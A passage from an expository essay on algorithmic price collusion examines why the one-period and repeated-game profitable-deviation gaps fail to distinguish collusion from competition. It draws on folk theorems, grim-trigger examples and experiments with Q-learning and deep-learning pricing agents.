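This happens because the gap is second-order near the Nash price. At the Nash price, a firm's profit is at its peak with respect to its own price, so a small change in that price barely lowers its profit. A small increase in its rival's price, however, raises its profit roughly in proportion. If both firms price slightly above the Nash price, their extra profit is therefore roughly proportional to the distance from it, while the gap is roughly proportional to the square of that distance. When the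 price rises from 1.50 to 1.60, the distance grows nearly fivefold and the extra profit a little more than fourfold, but the gap grows more than twentyfold.

With identical goods, the problem is the reverse. Suppose two firms have the same unit cost, and customers all buy from the cheaper one or split equally if the prices match. At any common price above cost, either firm can nearly double its profit by undercutting slightly, because it gets all the customers at almost the same margin. This holds as long as the smallest possible price cut is tiny compared with the margin. With 100 customers who each buy one unit and a unit cost of 1, each firm earns 5 at a price of 1.10 and could earn almost 10 by undercutting. At a price of 1.90, it earns 45 and could earn almost 90. The relative gap is about 100% in both cases, so it doesn't indicate how high the price is.

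The gap in money does differ between these two cases (almost 5 and almost 45), but an auditor would have to know the size of the market to judge whether 5 is large. The number of firms matters too. If ten firms share the customers, a firm that undercuts the others multiplies its profit by almost ten, even though customers are paying the same price as before.

A market can also have a high price and no gap. Chassang and Ortner mention the Diamond paradox (1971), in which customers must spend time or money to find out what each firm charges. A firm that lowers its price slightly attracts nobody, because customers elsewhere don't know about it. A firm that raises its price slightly loses nobody if the saving elsewhere isn't worth the search. In equilibrium, all firms may therefore charge the monopoly price, however many of them there are. The one-period gap is zero because each firm is playing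 a best response in the current period, and the high price doesn't depend on a threat of retaliation.

The one-period gap thus depends on both the price and how many customers a price cut would attract. An auditor can't compare gaps across markets without knowing how readily customers switch. Lowering the tolerance enough to catch the firms at 1.60 could also flag firms that aren't colluding, since several kinds of innocent behaviour produce gaps well above 2%.

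### False alarms

A large one-period gap can arise without collusion, because learning algorithms lose profit while they experiment. Suppose one firm in the standard duopoly charges the Nash price while the other's agent, still at the start of its training, picks at random from the 15 prices available to Calvano and colleagues' agents. The second firm would raise its average profit by 26% if it switched to the Nash price. Relative to the firm's profit, this gap is larger than the gap when both firms charge the monopoly price.

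An auditor who has the software can switch exploration off and measure the gap of the frozen policy, but customers faced the prices of the exploring agent. An auditor who has only a record of prices can average over time. The gap in a single period is never negative, so gaps from different periods cannot cancel out when averaged. The auditor should instead choose one change, such as charging 2% less every time, and average its gains and losses, as Chassang and colleagues do with bids. This works well if the agent's experiments are too low as often as they are too high, but here 13 of the 15 prices are above the Nash price.

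Averaging can also hide collusion. If both firms charge 1.60 half of the time and 1.30 the other half, a firm that always charged 2% less would gain 0.0036 when the price is 1.60 and lose 0.0055 when it is 1.30. The cut loses money on average, so the test misses the high prices. Chassang and colleagues warn similarly about pooling competitive and non-competitive auctions.

Lasting mistakes are harder to deal with than experiments because they don't average out. A firm that overestimates how loyal its customers are will keep its price too low or too high for as long as it holds that belief. The reply for construction firms, that they had many chances to learn and a lot to gain, is less convincing for algorithms. The Q-learning agents in the standard duopoly had hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso still found large gains that such agents had missed. An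 auditor who assumes that software would have found any profitable cut may mistake poor learning for collusion, and an order to stop retaliating would have no effect on an agent that never retaliates.

Price wars also produce gaps. If both firms charge 1.30, well below the Nash price, either could earn 6.4% more profit by charging about 1.405. This gap is larger than the one at 1.60, both in money and as a share of profit, although customers benefit from the low prices. The auditor can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the best deviation is a price increase or a cut. In the standard duopoly, both prices are below the Nash price if each firm would gain by raising its own price, and above it if each would gain by cutting its own.

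The check requires data on both firms, and it gives no clear answer when one firm's most profitable deviation is to raise its price and the other's is to lower it. For example, if one firm charges 1.60 and the other 1.925, the first would gain by charging more, although both prices are supracompetitive. In the Japanese auctions, too, one of the suspicious signs was that bidders passed up a chance to ask for *more*. A price war may also be the punishment that keeps prices high the rest of the time in a collusive scheme, and an auditor who ignores every period with low prices would discard this evidence.

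The most difficult false alarms come from firms that look ahead for reasons unrelated to their rivals' reactions. Limited stock is one such reason. A hotel that sells a room cheaply in advance may have to turn away a guest who would have paid more. Harrington describes the same effect in road maintenance, where winning a contract now can prevent a firm from bidding for a better one later. In one set of American auctions he discusses, firms bid higher when they had already committed more of their capacity.

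The effect can be large. Suppose in the standard duopoly, each unit a firm sells today reduces its later profit by 0.30 because its stock will run out. The true cost of a sale is then 1.30, not 1, and two competing firms would each charge about 1.736. An auditor who used a unit cost of 1 would find prices more than halfway from the Nash price to the monopoly price and a one-period gap of 7.4%, even though the gap is zero at the correct cost.

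Switching costs usually work in the opposite direction. If customers who buy today are likely to stay, a sale is worth more than its immediate margin, so the firm charges less than the price that would maximize its current profit. Firms that become more efficient with experience have a similar incentive, and Chassang and Ortner note that such firms might price below cost while competing. The direction of the best deviation helps distinguish these cases from collusion, because the firm would raise its current profit by charging more. It doesn't help with limited stock, where the best deviation is a price cut, as it is under collusion.

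Changing a price can also be costly, for instance if a shop has to relabel its shelves or inform its customers. Because the gap is second-order, even small costs can keep a price noticeably away from the best reply. A firm at 1.60 whose rival also charges 1.60 would gain 0.005 per period by moving to its best reply. If changing the price costs 0.02, the move is worthwhile only if the new price lasts at least four periods. The auditor can allow for this by comparing the gain over the expected life of the new price with the cost of the change, but needs an estimate of both.

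The auditor can handle all these cases by assuming that the firm maximizes current profit plus δ times the value of its future, rather than current profit alone. That value depends on what the firm sells and charges today. The auditor then needs much more information, such as how much stock the firm has, what it expects to sell later and how long customers stay. The near-tie test avoids most of that work in auctions, but it has no obvious counterpart in a market where every firm posts a price and sells something.

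To define competition, an auditor also has to decide which future consequences a competing firm may take into account. According to Chassang and Ortner, Kawai and colleagues let firms respond only to things that affect costs or demand, and require a firm's future profit to change smoothly with its current price, so that a slight undercut cannot set off a sudden punishment. Chassang and Ortner consider this "somewhat ad hoc" and list the right definition as an open question. Some limit is necessary, because if a firm may count the future profit it would lose when rivals retaliated, a member of a well-run cartel is also maximizing its profit over time, and its gap disappears.

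## Why can stable collusion have a gap of zero?

A stable cartel with a gap of zero is easy to construct in the standard duopoly. For example, both firms can follow grim trigger, Harrington's simple reward-punishment scheme, by charging 1.925 until one of them deviates and 1.473 forever after.

A firm that keeps to the rule earns 0.337 per period. If it breaks the rule, it does best to charge 1.662 once, which earns 0.412, and then to charge the Nash price like its rival, which earns 0.223 per period. Breaking the rule doesn't pay if

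0.337/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.412 + δ × 0.223/(1 − δ)

which is the same as δ ≥ (0.412 − 0.337)/(0.412 − 0.223). With unrounded profits, the threshold is about 0.39.

At the usual δ of 0.95, keeping to the rule is worth 6.75 and the best deviation only 4.65. A firm could also charge more than 1.925 without setting off the punishment, but it would earn less. Neither firm can earn more by switching from grim trigger to another rule, so the repeated-game gap is zero. It is also zero for two firms that charge 1.473 in every period whatever happens. The repeated-game gap is therefore the same for a perfect cartel and for perfect competition, although the one-period gap is 22% of profit for the cartel and zero for the competing firms.

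The monopoly price is the hardest one to sustain. The table gives the lowest δ at which grim trigger holds a lower price.

| Price charged by both firms | Gain from one undercut | Profit lost in each later period | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.0002 | 0.011 | 0.02 |
| 1.60 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.10 |
| 1.70 | 0.017 | 0.081 | 0.17 |
| 1.80 | 0.037 | 0.104 | 0.26 |
| 1.925 | 0.074 | 0.115 | 0.39 |

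Close to the Nash price, the gain from undercutting shrinks much faster than the extra profit from colluding, so even very impatient firms can sustain a price slightly above 1.473. With identical products, firms need the same patience to sustain any price above cost. In a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, N firms split the customers when their prices match, and they can sustain the monopoly price if δ is at least 1 − 1/N, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. Whatever the price, a firm that undercuts takes the whole market once instead of a 1/N share for ever.

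These thresholds show only which prices could last. At a δ of 0.35, two firms could sustain a price of 1.80, which gives a profit index of 91%, but Calvano and colleagues' agents reached only 16%.

The punishment doesn't have to be permanent either. Suppose the firms return to the monopoly price after a single period in which both have charged the Nash price. A firm that undercuts gains 0.074 and then loses 0.115 in the next period, so undercutting lowers its total discounted profit if δ is above about 0.65. The punishment deters undercutting because the high price returns only after both firms have charged the Nash price, whereas the rival in the earlier example returned to 1.925 regardless.

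### Credible threats don't help

Grim trigger at the monopoly price is one of very many equilibria. Under the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome of an infinitely repeated game. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives the standard version. Each player's minimum is the lowest profit the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. Any feasible combination of average profits that gives every player more than its minimum can arise in a Nash equilibrium. The players keep to the agreed actions, and if one departs, the others hold it to its minimum for ever.

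In the standard duopoly, if neither firm ever prices below cost, the worst a firm can do to its rival is to charge its cost of 1. The rival's best reply is to charge about 1.319, which earns it a profit of 0.069. Two patient firms could therefore have a gap of zero while each earned anything from just over 0.069 to the monopoly profit of 0.337. The competitive profit of 0.223 falls within this range, which includes permanent price wars as well as cartels.

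Some of these equilibria may rely on threats nobody would carry out. A firm that punishes its rival by selling at cost forever earns nothing itself. Subgame perfection excludes such threats because it also requires firms to want to carry out their retaliation.

But grim trigger passes this test. Once a firm has undercut, both charge the Nash price in every period. Each firm's price is then its best reply to the other's, so neither gains by abandoning the punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin credit James Friedman with the general result that patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, by credibly threatening to return to that equilibrium. Here the threat is to price competitively, so an auditor can't exclude it as unreasonable without also excluding ordinary competitive pricing.

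Harsher punishments can also be credible. In Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player construction, after a departure from the agreed actions, each player holds the other to its minimum for a fixed number of periods, and then both return to those actions. A player that refuses to take part in the punishment restarts it. This method can support every outcome in the two-player folk theorem with credible threats. With three or more players, a further condition is needed so that players can reward those who carried out a punishment. Subgame perfection therefore excludes particular rules, but hardly any of the prices those rules could support.

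### A complete list of equilibria

One can list every equilibrium of a small enough game instead of relying on a general theorem. Eschenbaum and Meylahn do this for the duopoly with three prices: the Nash price, the monopoly price and the price halfway between them. Each firm remembers only the last pair of prices, so there are nine states, and a firm's rule sets a price for each. That allows 19,683 rules per firm and almost 400 million pairs of rules. Only 101 of these pairs are Nash equilibria for at least one value of δ. Both firms use the same rule in 29 of them and different rules in the other 72.

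Eschenbaum and Meylahn classify each equilibrium by following play from all nine states and seeing where most of them lead.

| Where play mostly ends | Profit index | Number of equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Nash price | 0 | 28 |
| Halfway price | 0.70 | 48 |
| Monopoly price | 1 | 25 |

All 101 equilibria have a repeated-game gap of zero at the values of δ where they are equilibria, so the gap cannot distinguish between the three rows. Even the first row is less competitive than it looks, because 27 of its 28 equilibria contain the hidden schemes described earlier, which are grim triggers. In the remaining one, both firms charge the Nash price in all nine states, making it the only one of the 101 that is competitive and has no hidden collusive scheme.

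That count doesn't measure how likely collusion is, because the equilibria don't all exist at the same δ and learning agents may reach some far more often than others. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn trained Q-learning agents on 15 prices, the hidden kind of grim trigger hardly ever appeared. The agents that colluded almost always returned to high prices after a deviation. Eschenbaum and Meylahn later use this pattern to look for collusion in the structure of a pricing rule.

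The list also bears on the dispute about what Calvano and colleagues' agents had learned. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's main objection was that the agents also responded to a price increase with a cut. Yet in one of the equilibria that Eschenbaum and Meylahn draw in full, both firms charge the halfway price, and any departure from it, upwards or downwards, leads to one period at the Nash price. Punishing a price increase is unnecessary, but it doesn't reduce profits as long as neither firm raises its price. This response is therefore compatible with an exact collusive equilibrium, though the large gaps that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured suggest that the trained agents are not in one.

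### Learning that always ends in collusion

If competition and collusion are both equilibria, the outcome depends on how the agents learn. Wang and Wu designed a learning rule for which they could prove where the agents end up. Their firms choose how much to produce rather than what to charge, and the market price falls as total output rises. They learn in long blocks of periods called epochs. Each firm has a belief about how its rivals' output depends on recent history, and an epoch proceeds as follows:

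1. Each firm works out a nearly optimal response to its belief, with a little randomness, and keeps to it for the whole epoch.
2. At the end, the firm may run a statistical test of whether the rivals' observed behaviour fits its belief.
3. If the belief fails the test, the firm draws a new one at random.
4. If the belief passes, the firm usually keeps it but still draws a new one with a small probability. The more profit the firm expects, the smaller this probability is.

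Steps 2 and 3 push the firms towards equilibrium. A wrong belief eventually fails the test, so a situation can last only if all the beliefs are nearly right. Each firm then responds almost optimally to what its rivals actually do, so the situation is an ε-equilibrium. Wang and Wu can make ε as small as they like by adjusting the settings.

Step 4 determines which equilibrium survives. A firm abandons a good belief with probability ξ^f, where ξ is between 0 and 1 and f increases with the firm's expected profit. If ξ is 0.01, a firm with an f of 1 abandons its belief 1% of the time, and a firm with an f of 1.5 does so 0.1% of the time. This tenfold difference grows as ξ shrinks. The firm that expects the least profit is the most likely to upset the current arrangement, so the most durable arrangements are those in which the worst-off firm expects as much profit as possible. As ξ approaches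 zero, the firms spend almost all their time in such arrangements.

Competition is still an equilibrium here, but it doesn't last if there is a collusive equilibrium that is better for the worst-off firm. Wang and Wu show that there is one under these conditions:

- Some combination of outputs gives every firm more profit than the competitive equilibrium does.
- The firms are patient and remember enough past periods.
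- They observe each other's output with little noise.

Their construction resembles the short punishments above. After an unexpected observation, firms produce the competitive output for a fixed number of periods, long enough for the lost profit to exceed what a firm could gain by deviating once. In the standard duopoly, one period would be enough, since the lost profit of 0.115 exceeds the gain of 0.074.

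Under these conditions, and with suitable settings for the learning rule, every long-run outcome is an approximate equilibrium in which the worst-off firm earns more than the lowest profit any firm would make under competition. If the firms are identical and joint profit is highest when they all produce the same amount, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level. A longer memory never reduces the profit that the worst-off firm expects, and its actual profit differs only slightly from what it expects.

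For these agents, a small gap and collusion always occur together in the long run, so an auditor who treated the small gap as a sign of competition would always be wrong.

The conditions under which Wang and Wu call collusion "inevitable" are demanding. Firms must know how their profits depend on everyone's output, begin and end their epochs together, and restart the market repeatedly. The number of histories they must consider also grows quickly with memory. The theorem describes a limit in which exploration becomes extremely rare, and agents might take a very long time to get near it. Wang and Wu prove the result only for quantities, but this seems less important because the main steps of the proof would probably also work for prices on a grid. The theorem is best read as a proof that learning can favour collusive equilibria without anyone programming the agents to maximise joint profit,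 rather than as a forecast for commercial pricing software.

### Small gaps in markets that end

All of this assumes that the market has no known end. If the end is known, collusion unravels from the last period backwards, by the reasoning described earlier, which economists call backward induction. Hartline and colleagues cite a folk theorem for games with a long but finite life. However, *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1996) describes a version that requires players to have more than one possible equilibrium profit in the stage game, so that they can punish each other with the worse one at the end. The standard duopoly has only one stage-game equilibrium. If it ends on a known date, the only exact equilibrium outcome is competition throughout, so any collusion has a positive gap.

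Unfortunately, that gap can be tiny. In the earlier example of a 100-period cartel, undercutting in the final period added 0.22% to a firm's total profit. With T periods the gain is 22%/T, which is below 0.1% once T passes 220. In a market where software changes prices every hour for a year, the gain is 0.0025%. Radner's *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* shows more generally that, for any positive tolerance, collusion can last until the end of a sufficiently long market or for any shorter time.

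But Radner also proved that all ε-equilibria are close to competition when the number of firms is large compared with the life of the market. The firms in his model choose quantities, but a simple case with prices shows why the number of firms matters. Suppose N firms sell identical products and share the customers equally for T periods. A firm that undercuts in the last period multiplies that period's profit by almost N, which raises its total profit by a fraction of about (N − 1)/T. Over 100 periods, this increase is about 1% with two firms and 49% with 50.

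An auditor might object that a 22% gain is not small just because it comes at the end of a long market. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, make this objection precise by requiring a player's gain from any deviation to be at most ε when valued at the time of the deviation, not at the start of the game. In their example, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. With a grim trigger, the only profitable deviation is to defect in the last period, which gains 1. If the last period is 100 periods away and δ is 0.95, that gain is worth only 0.006 at the start, so cooperation passes with a tolerance of 0.01. But the gain is 1 when valued at the time of the defection, so for any tolerance below 1 the players must always defect.

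The choice of average also matters here. Mailath and colleagues note that Radner considered valuing deviations when they occur but averaged the gain over all the remaining periods. In the standard duopoly with a tolerance of 0.003 per period, a gain of 0.074 is then within the tolerance if at least 25 periods remain, so the firms could collude until shortly before the end. Mailath and colleagues count the whole gain, which rules this out.

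The stricter rule solves the problem in a prisoner's dilemma, where players can only cooperate fully or not at all, but not in a market where firms can vary their prices finely and so collude a little. Suppose the standard duopoly has a known end and no discounting. The firms charge the prices below, and if either undercuts, both return to the Nash price for good.

| Period | Price | Gain from undercutting | Later profit lost |
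|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 1.50 | 0.0002 | none |
| Second to last | 1.65 | 0.0103 | 0.0112 |
| Third to last | 1.925 | 0.0742 | 0.0776 |
| All earlier periods | 1.925 | 0.0742 | more than 0.0776 |

In the last period, undercutting the price of 1.50 gains a firm only about 0.1% of that period's profit. But each firm earns 0.0112 more at 1.50 than at the Nash price, and the threat of losing this extra profit as a punishment is enough to support a price of 1.65 in the period before. The threat of losing the extra profit from both periods is enough to support the monopoly price in every earlier period. No deviation gains more than 0.0003 in total, even when valued at the time a firm makes it. The same prices also work with δ at 0.99.

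Benoît and Krishna give the general theorem, which they attribute to Chou and Geanakoplos. It applies to games in which players can vary their actions continuously and some other outcome is better for everyone than the stage-game equilibrium. If the players are patient and the game is long enough, any positive tolerance for the *total* gain from deviating is enough to sustain every outcome in the folk theorem. An auditor therefore can't solve the problem by choosing a small tolerance and a sensible unit.

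Setting the tolerance to zero isn't practical either, because the auditor doesn't know the firms' exact profits. Mailath and colleagues prove that rules without randomness meet their condition with tolerance ε if and only if they form a subgame-perfect equilibrium of some game whose payoffs differ from the original game's by at most ε/2. If the auditor's profit figures could be off by ε/2, rules with a measured gap of ε might be an exact equilibrium in the real market.

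### Collusion within a selling season

Airline seats and hotel rooms are sold in markets with a fixed end. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, tested whether agents collude in such a market despite the backward-induction argument. They used the demand formula of the standard duopoly with 1,000 potential customers per period. Each firm began each 20-period selling season with 8,800 units, or 440 per period. The limited stock raised the competitive price to 1.693, because a firm gains less from undercutting when it can't serve all the extra customers. The monopoly price remained at 1.925, where each firm would sell about 365 units per period.

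The agents used two common deep-learning methods, PPO and DQN. They saw the latest prices and the remaining stock. PPO agents trained for 1,000 seasons and DQN agents for 50,000. Both kinds of agent first learned to compete, while their rivals were still behaving almost randomly. As the rivals became more predictable, prices rose gradually. At the end of training, the average profit index was 0.43 for PPO and 0.23 for DQN, using an average that is lower when gains are unequal.

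Friedrich and colleagues found that two trained DQN agents raised their prices during a season, then both undercut near the end. The agents had apparently learned that nobody could punish a late price cut, but had not extended that reasoning back to the start of the season. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that agents are unlikely to discover the whole chain of reasoning through random exploration. Collusion also tended to increase with season length, as expected if longer seasons leave more time for punishment.

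The size of the agents' gap is less clear. Because backward induction rules out collusion in exact equilibrium, at least one agent in a colluding pair must be able to gain by deviating. When Friedrich and colleagues forced one agent to undercut in the first or the ninth period, it roughly broke even over the season, and its rival lost about 0.2%. The agent undercut only once each time and then went back to its own rule, so a better-planned deviation might have earned more.

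A calculation suggests that the gap could be small even if both firms charged the monopoly price all season. Each firm would have about 1,500 units left over, more than enough to serve the extra customers it would gain by undercutting its rival in the final period. That undercut would increase its total profit over the 20 periods by about 1.1%. An agent would have to detect this difference amid the noise from its own exploration and its rival's. Imperfect learning and a small incentive may therefore both be part of the explanation.

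### Ruling out rules that depend on history

The main reply is to change the definition of competition so that it requires more than a zero gap. A firm's price would also have to ignore any history that no longer affects anyone's profit. The firm could respond to costs, demand or remaining stock, but not to a rival having undercut it last week. Economists call such rules Markov strategies. Kawai and colleagues' restriction on competitive bidders follows the same idea.

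This definition works well in the standard duopoly, where past prices affect neither costs nor demand, so a competitive firm's price can't depend on them. If a rival never reacts to past prices, undercutting it today doesn't reduce later profits, and the repeated-game gap reduces to the one-period gap. Two firms that always charge 1.925 have a gap of 22%, and the only price with no gap is 1.473. Of the 101 equilibria in the three-price game, only the one in which both firms charge the Nash price in every state qualifies as competitive.

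*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), an experimental study, makes the same distinction in a different game. Two sellers compete for 50 periods, and the seller with the higher price loses the sale. The sellers can sustain the competitive price of 2 without conditions, but any higher price requires rules that depend on history and deter undercutting. Such rules can sustain a price of 10, which gives the highest joint profit.

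The definition preserves the idea that competition and collusion are different kinds of equilibrium, but it requires a second measurement. The auditor has to show a frozen policy different past prices and see whether the price it sets changes. When the gap is zero, only this measurement can distinguish collusion from competition. The gap is still useful for finding agents that charge high prices without reacting to anything, since each could profit by undercutting the others.

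The auditor also has to test prices that never occur in the market. Two firms using grim trigger charge 1.925 in every period, so their records look the same as those of two firms that would charge 1.925 whatever the other did, until someone undercuts. But if the auditor tests every state, the 27 equilibria with a hidden grim trigger also fail, even when the firms are charging the Nash price and customers are not harmed. The definition doesn't settle whether to call these equilibria collusive, which is a legal and practical question.

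Nearly every trained agent would also fail the condition if it were applied strictly. A Q-learning agent in the standard duopoly has 225 rows in its table, many of which it rarely visited during training, so the rows are very unlikely to all produce the same price. Eschenbaum and Meylahn warn that a policy's response in a rarely visited state may be arbitrary. An agent might also respond to past prices for a competitive reason. If its rival's price tends to persist, last period's price helps to predict the current one, and a competitive firm would use that prediction to choose its best reply. The auditor therefore needs to know both whether the agent reacts to past prices and whether that reaction makes undercutting unprofitable.

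A deeper difficulty is that history can matter for profit just because of when firms set prices. In *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II*, two firms take turns setting prices, so each firm chooses its price knowing that its rival's will stay fixed for a while. The rival's price affects the firm's profit, so a Markov strategy may respond to it. The model has many equilibria in which the market settles at one focal price, and others in which prices cycle endlessly. The definition can't exclude these equilibria, because the firms respond only to relevant history. A stricter condition prohibiting any response to a rival's price would also exclude ordinary competition, since a firm's best price depends on its rival's.

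High prices may not require a threat. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) considers a game in which each seller chooses an algorithm, and some of the algorithms ignore the history of play. Friedrich and colleagues summarise its main finding as showing that prices near the monopoly level can arise when one firm adopts a standard learning algorithm and the other then chooses a pricing policy that doesn't respond to it. Neither firm is threatening to punish an undercut, because the learner uses past prices to improve its own profit and the other firm doesn't use them.

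Lamba and Zhuk (2022) go furthest in *Pricing with algorithms*. In their model, an algorithm is a rule that turns the rival's current price into the firm's own price. Algorithms react almost instantly, but firms can replace them only at random times, so each firm is committed to its algorithm for a while. When a firm can choose a new algorithm, the rival's current one affects its profit, so a Markov strategy can depend on it.

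With only two prices, competitive and monopoly, there are four possible algorithms: always charge the competitive price, always charge the monopoly price, match the rival, or do the opposite of the rival. Suppose firm A always charges the competitive price and firm B can choose a new algorithm. At first, B earns the competitive profit whether it always charges the competitive price or matches A, because A's price is still competitive. But if B matches, then when it is A's turn to choose an algorithm, A can do better by switching to matching too and starting from the monopoly price, where both then stay. B also gains from this, so it should choose matching.

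Lamba and Zhuk extend the argument to any finite number of prices under simplifying assumptions, such as ruling out algorithms that produce endless price cycles. In every Markov perfect equilibrium (Markov strategies that are best responses in every situation), both firms earn more than the competitive profit, and at least one eventually earns close to the monopoly profit or more. If an auditor computed the gap from every situation in this model, two firms that always chose the competitive price would have a positive gap. Firms using Markov strategies could have a gap of zero only if both earned more than the competitive profit.

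## How large is the gap in agents that have learned to price high?

Trained agents don't necessarily reach any of the equilibria in the theory, so only experiments can show how large their gap is. Calvano and colleagues made the first measurement and found the average loss of 0.2% mentioned earlier. Both Q-learning agents played best responses in about half of the sessions. On these figures, the agents came close to a collusive equilibrium of the repeated game, with high prices and almost no gap.

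Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel object that testing a few deviations can't establish this. Their paper *Artificial Collusion*, as summarised by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, shows that two pricing rules can reproduce the whole pattern of the forced-undercut experiment without being an equilibrium or containing a reward-punishment scheme. The rival cuts its price, prices recover and the undercut loses money, yet some other deviation would have been profitable. A proper test therefore has to check every way one firm could change its rule.

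Den Boer and colleagues did this exhaustively for two prices. With 15 prices and 225 states, a firm has 15²²⁵ possible rules, which is too many to list. The dynamic programming described earlier finds the best rule without checking each one.

### The best deviation in 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran this calculation for both agents in each of their 1,024 pairs. They first repeated the test with a single undercut and got much the same result as the original experiment. In 946 pairs (92%), the undercut lowered the agent's total profit. On average, the agent gained 0.035 in the first period, then lost 0.208 in discounted profit while prices fell and recovered. In the other 78 pairs, the rival also reacted, but too mildly to cancel the gain.

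The best possible deviation did far better, raising an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average (median 16.2%, maximum 93.7%). Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair. Each pair's ε-Nash gap is the larger of its two agents' gains, so the average gap must be at least 17.5%.

This doesn't contradict the 0.2% if, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think, that figure covers only a change to the agent's next price, after which the agent goes back to following its own table. The same distinction would explain why one study counts about half of its sessions as equilibria and the other counts one pair in 1,024.

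The results may also differ because the agents were trained differently. The 1,024 pairs trained for a fixed two million periods, restarting from random prices every 10,000, while Calvano and colleagues trained theirs until the agents' preferred prices stopped changing. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then trained five more pairs using Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule. The single undercut failed in all five, and the best deviation gained 10.4% on average. Ten agents are a small sample, but an average of 10.4% would be very unlikely if the true figure for all deviations were 0.2%, so longer training seems to account for only part of the difference.

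If both agents charge 1.775, roughly the average price in these pairs, and the rival never reacts, the demand formula implies that an agent does best by charging about 1.603 in every period. It then earns 0.353 instead of 0.322, or 9.7% more. The measured gain of 17.5% is nearly twice as large. Some of the difference may come from pairs in which the two agents charge unequal prices, since the more expensive firm has much more to gain from a cut.

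But a rival that reacts can also be easier to profit from than one that doesn't. Suppose the rival's table happens to set a price of 1.925 after any period in which the agent charged 1.60. The agent can then charge 1.60 in every period and raise its discounted profit by about 26%. Frozen tables contain many accidental responses like this, and dynamic programming finds them. Whatever the causes, a firm that planned around its rivals' reactions could still earn more by departing from the high prices.

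### Is the rival's reaction a punishment?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested whether the agents had learned a punishment rule. After the forced price increase described earlier, the rival cut its price from about 1.78 to about 1.51, a response they credit Epivent and Lambin with discovering. Epivent and Lambin also shifted the range of available prices below the Nash price and found that agents "punished" moves *up* towards the Nash price. But an exact collusive equilibrium can contain such responses, so they don't settle whether the agents had learned a punishment rule.

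Some agents behave differently. Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, trained 100 pairs of agents that used neural networks instead of tables. Their average price was 1.646, or 0.38 on the price index. When Banerjee raised the rival's price by two steps (about 0.16) for five periods, the agent raised its own by 0.099. When the rival's price fell by two steps, the agent cut its own by 0.057. An agent forced to undercut its rival lost money, but Banerjee tested only one chosen cut and did not search for the most profitable deviation.

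These agents look more like the firms in the theory, but their design may explain part of the resemblance. They chose among six moves defined relative to the rival's price, such as matching it or pricing one step below it. An agent that always picked "match" would follow its rival's price up and down without having learned anything about punishment.

The test that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso consider most important tracks where prices go from each of the 225 states. In 914 pairs, prices ended at the same point or in the same cycle from every state. These pairs would return to high prices after any disturbance, so their return after an undercut needs no special explanation. Training did make the return more likely and faster. Prices returned in 99.2% of trials with trained agents, after about five periods, compared with 70.4% of trials with randomly filled tables, after about 14.

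This test seems less decisive than they suggest. Firms that use the one-period punishment described earlier also return to the monopoly price from every state, and if they are patient enough, they are in an exact collusive equilibrium. So a pair that always returns to the monopoly price may or may not deter undercutting. The profit from the best deviation shows whether it does, so the 17.5% is the stronger evidence.

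In another test, trained agents faced a program that played grim trigger and began by cooperating. Within four periods, 1,577 of the 2,048 agents had undercut it, and they never returned to cooperation. An agent with a frozen table can't learn that it has met a new opponent, and the starting price may have been unfamiliar to many of the agents. So the test shows that they could not recognise a rival willing to collude, but not that their original partners had failed to deter them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two working punishment rules by hand, one forgiving and one permanent, and both fitted in the same 225 rows, so the size of the table was not the obstacle.

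### Agents paired with strangers

Agents that priced high with their training partners priced much lower, on average, with agents from other training runs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze the trained agents and randomly matched agents from different runs 2,000 times. The price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and 7.4% of the new pairs priced below the Nash level. The index was almost the same, 0.138, when the matched agents came from pairs that had settled at the same price. If each agent had learned a collusive strategy of its own, one might expect it to collude with other agents trained in the same way.

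Calvano and colleagues had already paired agents with new partners while learning was switched on. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. They also cite Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, who switched learning off in a version with 20 prices and found that agents with new partners priced at the Nash level on average. However, when each agent could remember only its own last price, collusion persisted after a change of partner.

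Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that collusion here is a convention of the pair and not a strategy that either agent has. The results support this, but a convention can still be an equilibrium. If two agents had grim triggers set at the same high price and started from a random state, as in this test, they would price competitively in 224 cases out of 225, because each would treat the starting prices as a departure. But if they started at the high price, neither could gain by undercutting. Re-matching measures whether high prices survive a change of partner, but it can't replace calculating what each agent could gain against the partner it has.

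### Beliefs that are never tested

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that these prices persist, even though an agent could earn 17.5% more by changing its rule, because the agents are in a self-confirming equilibrium. In this kind of equilibrium, each player does the best it can given what it *believes* the others would do, but unlike in a Nash equilibrium, these beliefs have to be correct only about what happens while everyone plays as usual. Players can stay wrong about other situations indefinitely because those situations never arise.

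A Q-learning agent has no explicit beliefs about its rival, but the entries in its table play the same role. Suppose both agents charge 1.775 in every period. The entry for 1.775 is 6.44, which is correct, since it equals 20 times the per-period profit of 0.322. The entry for 1.603 is 6.20, which is out of date because the agent learned it when the rival was still pricing almost at random. Charging 1.603 and then continuing optimally would be worth 7.57, or 17.5% more than charging 1.775 forever. But the agent always picks the price with the highest entry, so it keeps charging 1.775 and never corrects the entry for 1.603.

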